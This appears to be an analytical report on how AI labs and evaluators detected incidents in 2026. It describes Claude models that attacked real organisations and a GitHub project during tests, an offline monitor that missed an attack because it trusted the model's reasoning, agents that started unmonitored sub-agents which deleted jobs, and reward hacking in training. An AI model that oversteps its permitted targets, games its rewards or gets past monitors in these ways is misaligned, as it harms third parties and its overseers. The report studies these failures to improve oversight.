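Two other METR projects at Anthropic suggest that generous access does not guarantee a report that readers can check. In one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked under older terms and saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

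For the second project, METR had access to sensitive internal data and interviewed staff about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this study is separate from METR's investigation of the incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that the researchers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

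Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

That second reason is weaker for a study of failures. A list of training methods that speed up research is valuable to a competitor, but a description of how agents came to misbehave is mostly a warning. But the two can overlap. OpenAI cut some details of its research model's training that anyone looking for the cause of the attack would want to know.

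### An evaluator reads its own records

An outside evaluator that runs its own tests already has the transcripts, so it doesn't have to ask a company for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the transcripts when something went wrong during one of its tests in July. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, AISI reported the incident on 4 August, at most five weeks after the test.

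When the model could not complete the task, it turned to a real software project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to persuade the project's owner to accept the code, but the attempt failed. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had also judged the behaviour severe.

AISI could change the conditions and see how the model reacted, which the team at OpenAI could not do. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian article on AISI's later analysis, reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute explicitly told the model that there was a real person on the other side. This makes it less likely that the model attacked simply because nobody had told it the target was real, a question that a transcript of the original run could not have settled.

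AISI also found that during attacks the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and that it rarely considered the harm it might do. Such mistakes make a model harder to monitor, because a dangerous action can look harmless to anyone who accepts the model's reasoning before it. A monitor would need to check whether the target really is simulated, for instance by looking up whether the address the model is contacting belongs to the test.

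AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it was reviewing the consequences of its own decision to connect the test to the internet. It has since decided to run future tests offline.

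## Anthropic's search of past transcripts and the incident it first missed

Unlike AISI, Anthropic did not know which of its tests had gone wrong, or whether any had. After learning in July 2026 of OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face, it began a retrospective search, which means going back through stored transcripts for a kind of event that nobody was looking for when they were recorded.

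The transcripts were records of cybersecurity tests, not of public use. In each test, Claude had to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as capture the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests that went wrong. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

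### Three incidents in two days

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began notifying the three affected organisations, but it could reach only two of them at first. It told the public on 30 July.

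The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. A team that relied on complaints would have heard nothing for three months and might never have learned of the incidents.

Routine checks had not found the incidents either. Anthropic later acknowledged that its security work in the spring had missed tests, especially those built by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not give the sample size. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

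The table includes the incident that the July search missed.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
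| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of tokens |

### The transcripts that the July search missed

In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR's investigation found a set from other tests that had also had internet access. They scanned this set and discovered the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September (*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, The Straits Times).

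The July search had been agentic, meaning that an AI agent decided where to look. An agent can quickly explore a large, untidy collection, and Anthropic chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents soon. But an agent searching this way may never open some files, and its report may not mention that it skipped them.

The 141,006 runs included only those in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and until that week Anthropic had believed that these tests had no connection. The missed transcripts seem to have been outside that set, so the search probably failed because it didn't cover them. If so, a more capable model reading the same runs would still have missed the January incident. Someone needed to list every place where Anthropic and its partners stored test transcripts and check whether the search had covered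 each one.

Anthropic has not disclosed how many transcripts were in the missed set or why the agent overlooked them.

A search for runs in which a model repeatedly failed to stop might have found the January incident, even if nobody suspected a problem involving the internet. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command for doing so from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. A team that read this run might have repaired the command before the April tests. The repair could have mattered, because when Anthropic later replayed the research model's run and gave the model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

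### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The search covered every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had started.

In the wider search, a filter that used little compute first selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts.

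The filter made the work affordable. If a model reviewed each transcript for 2.5 cents, the price of summarising a long agent transcript at Clio's 2024 rates, the 9.2 million transcripts would cost $230,000, compared with about $12 million for all 481 million. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work, and one minute is far too short because the runs in the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of activity.

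People still have to check what the model flags. If Claude wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms, and checking them at ten minutes each would take one person most of a working year. Anthropic has not published the number of transcripts that Claude flagged or that people read.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This does not rule out milder cases, which a near-miss team would also want to see. In a separate review of recent internal tests, Anthropic had found several sandbox faults that models had used without compromising any outside system. It described these faults only in general terms.

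### Why finding nothing more does not measure recall

A two-stage search finds a case only if both stages recognise it. If they make their mistakes independently:

recall = recall of the filter × recall of the model

With a filter that catches 95% of cases and Claude catching 90% of those it receives, the search finds about 86% of cases. Claude can't correct the filter's mistakes because it never receives the transcripts that the filter rejects. The filter rejected about 472 million transcripts in this search. If one in 10 million of them held an incident, Anthropic would have missed about 47 incidents.

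Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small check on the wider search. A search with a recall of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result would be compatible with missing half of all incidents even if these four were a random sample. They weren't a random sample. Earlier searches had already found them, so they were probably easier to find than most, and the staff who designed the wider search knew what they looked like.

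Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts would not help much when incidents are so rare. By the rule of three, finding no incidents in a sample of 100,000 would rule out only rates above 3 in 100,000, which could still mean about 14,000 missed incidents.

A better test would be to plant known cases, as OpenAI did with its coding monitor. If 60 varied examples were hidden among the real transcripts and the search found them all, it would probably find at least 95% of similar cases. Anthropic does not report such a test.

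A separate record of the same events would also help. Suppose a transcript search finds 12 runs that reached the internet and a search of network logs finds 10, with 8 in common (all invented figures). Biologists use a simple formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and it applies here too:

estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in both

This gives 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The two searches found 14 different runs between them, so the estimate is that they missed one. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the wider one found those three and a fourth. For these searches the formula would give four, which would mean that no incidents were missed. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and Anthropic relied on AI models to read the transcripts both times, so both searches could have missed an incident that such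 models can't recognise.

If we don't know what share of incidents a search finds, it can support only a provisional conclusion. METR (2026) worded its own result provisionally in August, saying that it had carried out an "initial scan" of its tests and "currently" had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

### A conclusion that Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. In Anthropic's view, the models attacked real systems mainly because their instructions led them to think everything they could reach was simulated. It based this view largely on what the models had written in their chains of thought.

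On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other members of Congress questioned this evidence in a letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what is driving its behaviour. The members asked what made an inference from transcripts strong enough to support the classification, and whether Anthropic had tested it in any other way.

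By the end of August, Anthropic was describing a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several experiments had weakened the July account. In one, researchers took the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but usually did not do so during the task.

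The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, which rose to 88% when the researchers added signs that the network was real. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish.

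Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. When researchers added a notice that access was forbidden, the share of reruns in which it interacted with the real site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they would be less reliable with Mythos 5. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it had taken three turns in between.

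In July Anthropic had warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but it had also listed the research model's decision to stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism" that tighter controls on tests and further work on alignment could overcome this kind of risk. That decision turned out to be a particularly poor basis for optimism. When researchers replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

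The September findings have weaknesses too. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Its attempts to read the models' internal activity gave the findings only weak support. It has not studied the January incident in the same depth. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected a statement that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, because the model had entered only one.

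Anthropic was right to notify the affected organisations within days, because those organisations did not know that an AI model had been in their systems. It had less reason to classify the cause so soon. It could have published the dates, the damage and the open connection in July, and addressed the models' beliefs after running the experiments.

### From incidents to new tests

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, in which every system is simulated. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

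These percentages don't predict how often the models would do the same in real use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, and it agrees with other evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual. In a replay of the separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

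Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it now thinks that leaving one set of exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake and probably made the model worse behaved. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic had trained one version with them and one without, and it chose the one without, which employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range that Anthropic had seen from chance before.

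### How the monitors did

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents if they had been running. The table shows the results for two of the monitors. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks each action before the agent takes it. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and was designed mainly to catch sabotage.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
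|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor's result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying. The monitor flagged only 1% of actions because it treated them as permitted when the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

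One per cent of the nearly 1,900 actions in that run is about 19 flags. A monitor may flag as many actions in a harmless run of the same length, so the count is useful only when compared with the rate for ordinary work. Anthropic judged that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

A monitor that never saw the reasoning would have missed the attack in the research model's run, where the monitor flagged only the reasoning and none of the instructions, actions or results. A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

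The classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop customers from misusing its models for hacking would have blocked all three runs almost immediately. They react to the test's instructions, which openly describe an attack exercise, so they would also block a harmless run of the same test. Anthropic turns off these classifiers and auto mode in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. The result is therefore better evidence about how the classifiers would work in customers' use than about whether a monitor could have supervised the tests.

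Anthropic also reports that monitors it built after the incidents to block sandbox escapes reliably catch this behaviour. It gives no figures, and the result is open to the same objection as OpenAI's July replay, because the monitors' designers already knew about the events. In the meantime, Anthropic is running an additional offline monitor on its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents of this kind.

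### Would Anthropic have noticed by itself?

Anthropic answered the August letter on 24 August. In a reply on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and said it gave no indication that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. They had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic had started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar also asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

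Anthropic has presented the July search as a proactive review that found breaches the victims had missed. It also conceded in July that live monitoring, or a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs by either company, could have exposed the problem sooner. That concession supports Casar's criticism more than it answers it. The speed of the search supports the criticism too, because staff found three incidents in just two days once they looked for them, but they looked only after an accident at another company.

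Anthropic had also told Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. He replied that nobody outside the company could check this claim without the logs. The September report partly met this objection by giving the monitor results and the experiments that Casar had asked about, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. It had said in July that it was withholding the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

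Casar had also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual activity in the tests before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic, and who was responsible for reviewing any network logs. Anthropic has said that neither company knew of the open connection until the July review. The September report does not say whether anyone saw the traffic without understanding it, as OpenAI's staff did in May, or whether network logs exist. If they do, they could also provide the independent record needed to estimate how many incidents the transcript searches missed.

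## Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats and dismissed warnings

Anthropic normally runs classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months between May 2025 and April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers, so Anthropic received no biological-weapons alerts from them. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August. The exchanges came from paid feedback work, including some red-teaming, and not from public use.

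The cause was a setting Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so a team that read every flag it received would have seen nothing wrong.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even people trying to make known chemical or biological weapons. Such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

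Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains how Anthropic found the gap. In the month the gap closed, Anthropic learned of a separate problem on these platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Investigating that incident may have led staff to the larger gap, but this is a guess.

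### Going back through the transcripts

Anthropic had kept the transcripts themselves despite the setting. The company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
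| Red-teamers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a few conversations that could have helped either legitimate research or weapons work. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk.

The review was weakest on the red-team transcripts. Someone who took a red-teaming job to get dangerous answers would have produced transcripts that looked like ordinary red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts (8%). They found nothing concerning in the 30, but that result is consistent with up to about 35 concerning transcripts in the whole group. At ten minutes each, one person could have read the remaining 348 in about a week and a half. The Next Web also doesn't report the recall of Sonnet 5's search, so nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how many transcripts it missed.

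Anthropic was reassured partly because most conversations were short, and it thinks that serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. Short conversations can also amount to repeated contact, since the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would show whether anyone had spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking chats.

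### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

Anthropic rates the risks from known and novel weapons separately. In February, with the gap still open, it had published a rating of "very low" for known ones. It now thinks that the rating should have been "low", because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". (Its rating for misalignment also rose from very low to low in August, but mainly because of the cybersecurity incidents.)

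The correction makes sense even though the review found no misuse. A risk rating describes what could go wrong under the existing safeguards, and in February one of them was missing for 50,000 people.

Anthropic also concluded that "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The reasoning is sound, and a simple formula shows why:

average number of open gaps = new gaps per month × average months until someone finds one

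In an invented example, a company accidentally creates one gap every six months. If staff take a month to find each gap, the company has about 0.17 open gaps on average, so it usually has none. If they take eleven months, it has nearly two on average. One long-lived gap doesn't establish the average time to discovery, but it makes the one-month assumption hard to defend.

The Risk Report describes other similar failures. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. In another case, filters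 meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed.

A company that looks for gaps and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither. thezvi therefore considered the report moderately good news, despite finding several of the failures alarming. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones.

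### A list of every place a model runs

To find gaps like these, a team needs an inventory of every place where a model runs. It should compile the list from sources outside its own monitoring system, such as computing bills or access keys, because a model uses computing power whether or not anyone logs its activity. Each entry should list an owner, the safeguards that should be active, where the records go, and what share of them a person or a monitor reads.

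Anthropic has published something like the last column for its staff's use of Claude. The table shows what Anthropic's two offline monitors covered, according to a summary by ai.rud.is. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and the other also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
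| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, from software connected directly to the model | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The percentages apply only to traffic that reaches the monitors. Anthropic excluded some non-coding use, and the monitors did not cover some employees at all, including the one whose agent started the other agents on the cluster. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

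Anthropic also plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and has AI analyse the logs. It has not yet reached that state or described a complete inventory. What went wrong suggests that an inventory is needed, because without one, staff might not count the contractor platforms as critical development work, just as they did not see them as a risk in February.

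### Checking that records arrive

An inventory records which classifiers should be running, but someone still has to check that they are. A program could do this every day by sending each platform a harmless test message that the classifier should recognise, then checking whether the classifier blocked it and whether a flag appeared in the reviewers' queue. On the contractor platforms, both checks would have failed on the first day. The program would need to use an ordinary contractor's account and settings, because the same test run through the public chat service could have passed every day for eleven months.

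An absence of flags can also be a warning. Sonnet 5 flagged 440 transcripts over the eleven months, or about 40 a month, excluding those from Anthropic's own teams. If the usual classifiers would have flagged a similar number, a month with no flags should have made someone suspicious, especially on a platform where red-teamers were deliberately asking for dangerous material. Anthropic does not report either kind of check, so these too are inferences from the case.

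### Too many training tasks to vet

While Anthropic was dealing with missing warnings from contractors, it was getting too many from its training environments. Each environment combines a task with the tools for doing it and a program that scores the result. Faulty scoring can reward a model for cheating, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and it has been building tools to catch reward hacking since that model.

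Staff sometimes caught the problem early. In February 2026 they noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

By the spring, an automated system was reviewing every environment before and during training runs. But a person had to decide whether each flag was right, and Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. If 100 flags arrive each week and staff can review 80 (invented figures), 240 will be waiting after 12 weeks, which is three weeks' work. A model may keep learning to cheat from a flawed environment while the flag awaits review.

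Anthropic also found that it had accidentally let the model's chain of thought affect its score in some training runs. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its reasoning. In passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimates that this affected at least 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It says it had believed it had removed almost all the causes, but then found more.

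In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while owners tested and repaired their environments. Rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification. During the freeze Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and every repaired one had to be recertified before returning to training. The 10% includes broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, so it doesn't measure how many environments had taught Claude to cheat.

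A freeze stops the backlog from growing but doesn't speed up vetting. If production returns to its old pace, the backlog will grow again unless the new specification prevents enough faults or the new review process handles flags faster. Anthropic has not published figures on either.

### True warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It does not say how many flags they dismissed or whether this happened before or after the freeze.

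To see what effect unchecked training environments could have, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the normally trained models behaved as badly. The experiment shows what kind of damage wrongly dismissing a warning can contribute to. It doesn't show how much a dismissal would contribute in a real training run, which mixes such environments with many more sound ones. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its quality control may have contributed to the incidents it found in July.

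Anthropic has not explained why reviewers dismissed the flags. Time pressure and a habit of dismissing false alarms are both plausible reasons. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag but has not published them. A strict rule might require the reviewer to explain why a model could not exploit the reported fault. If 700 of every 1,000 flags are false and each dismissal takes 15 minutes longer, the rule would add 175 hours of review per 1,000 flags. That is one reason to also make the monitors more precise, which Anthropic expects to work on with environment owners.

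A second person should also read a sample of dismissed flags. If the other 300 of those 1,000 flags are real and reviewers uphold 240 of them, they wrongly dismiss 60. With the 700 false alarms, that makes 760 dismissals, so a random sample of 100 would contain about eight mistakes. The second reader should not know that a colleague has already dismissed the flag, and should not be someone waiting for the environment to go back into training.

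Without second readings, reviewers' mistakes can also make the monitor worse. Engineers who trust every verdict will think that 24% of the monitor's flags are real, when the true figure is 30%. If they then adjust the monitor to raise fewer of the flags that reviewers dismiss, it may stop flagging the faults that reviewers fail to recognise.

Programs can dismiss true warnings too. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, a second stage filters the flags, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. On thezvi's reading of the Risk Report, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. If the losses are random, a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still be caught eventually, but researchers may never see a kind of case that the filter always removes. Checking a weekly sample of the removed flags would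 help show whether the losses are random.

Reviewers also need practice on cases with known answers. A team could give each reviewer 40 environments, 20 of them flawed, and explain any mistakes straight away. It could later slip similar cases into the ordinary queue, since people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. A single round gives only a rough score, because a reviewer who wrongly passes 6 of the 20 flawed environments might have a long-run error rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Anthropic does not report second readings or training of this kind, so both are inferences, but the 80 flawed environments from its experiment would be good training material.

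## What leaves the company: public databases and legal reports

The warnings that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed became public only because Anthropic wrote about them. Researchers, journalists and most officials can't read a company's logs, so they depend on news stories, what companies choose to publish, and the reports that a few laws have begun to require.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a non-governmental project that relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of an AI system causing or nearly causing harm. Editors check each submission and file it with other accounts of the same event. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, while companies and governments hold much of the detail that engineers would need. The AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database are similar collections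 that also take submissions from the public.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software instead. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the web for news reports and classifies them. The OECD calls an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. A near-miss can therefore enter the monitor as a hazard, but only if a news outlet has covered it.

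News coverage can reveal harm that no log contains. For example, a reporter may learn that a user went to hospital a week after the conversation ended. Public databases also gather events from many companies, which no company's own team can do with its logs.

### Two entries for the same break-ins

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. The OECD monitor has at least two entries on these break-ins, and they differ on the harms and on the AI system's task. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* lists harm to reputation and to human or fundamental rights, and gives the task as "other". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* lists reputational harm and economic or property harm, and gives the task as detecting events or anomalies. The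 second entry's task is wrong, because the tests required the models to attack a network.

The OECD labels the summaries and the reasons for the classification as AI-generated, and warns readers not to report them as its official views. These break-ins have two entries, so anyone who counts entries will count them twice. A search for reputational harm will find both entries, but a search for economic or property harm will find only the second.

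The table compares the first entry with what an engineer at another company would need.

| Needed to prevent a repeat | What the OECD entry contains |
|---|---|
| Model versions | "Claude AI models" |
| The models' instructions | Nothing |
| The faulty setting, and who controlled it | A "misconfiguration" during cybersecurity testing |
| The sequence of actions | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems |
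| Safeguards active at the time | Nothing |
| How anyone noticed | An internal review, prompted by a similar OpenAI incident |

An engineer could learn from this entry to check the network settings of cybersecurity tests, but it leaves out that the instructions wrongly ruled out internet access and that an outside company had built the tests. The second entry attributes the harm to misconfigured test environments, which was Anthropic's main explanation in July, before it also found fault with the models' behaviour. A persistent reader could probably reach Anthropic's full account through the news articles section of either entry, so the monitor is more useful as an index than as a source of engineering lessons.

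### The near-misses that never become news

Public databases are biased towards harm, because a near-miss that nobody publicises can't enter them. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 near-misses and 10 harmful events in a year, and journalists cover one near-miss in 1,000 and half of the harmful events. A database built from that coverage would hold one near-miss and five harmful events. A reader would think near-misses were rarer than harmful events, though they were a hundred times as common.

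The bias also distorts comparisons between companies. If one company publishes 4 of its 10 incidents and another publishes none of its 30 (invented figures), the first will look worse. The databases also can't be used to calculate failure rates, because news stories don't report how many agent runs ended without trouble.

Collecting reports from several sources can capture most incidents, as it has in aviation. The longer version of Wei and Heim cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. AI near-misses may be harder to capture this way, because a bird strike often leaves a dent or stain that a mechanic can find, while an agent's near-miss may leave no trace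 outside the company's logs.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A legal duty to report could cover events that journalists never hear about. The rules that matter most to the companies in these cases come from the European Union, California and New York. China and South Korea also require reports about general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim.

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

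| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | What counts | Is a near-miss covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
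| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days | The same harms; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Only as background to a report on a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; if death or serious injury is imminent, 24 hours, to an authority such as the police | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
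| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Close to California's definition | As in California |

#### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because it probably has no systems to apply to until the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73 among the exceptions. But in July the European Union postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

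Even after those dates, the rules will cover a system that was already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the changes that centralise enforcement. For these systems, the AI Office can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its data, so it could obtain transcripts that will never appear in a public database.

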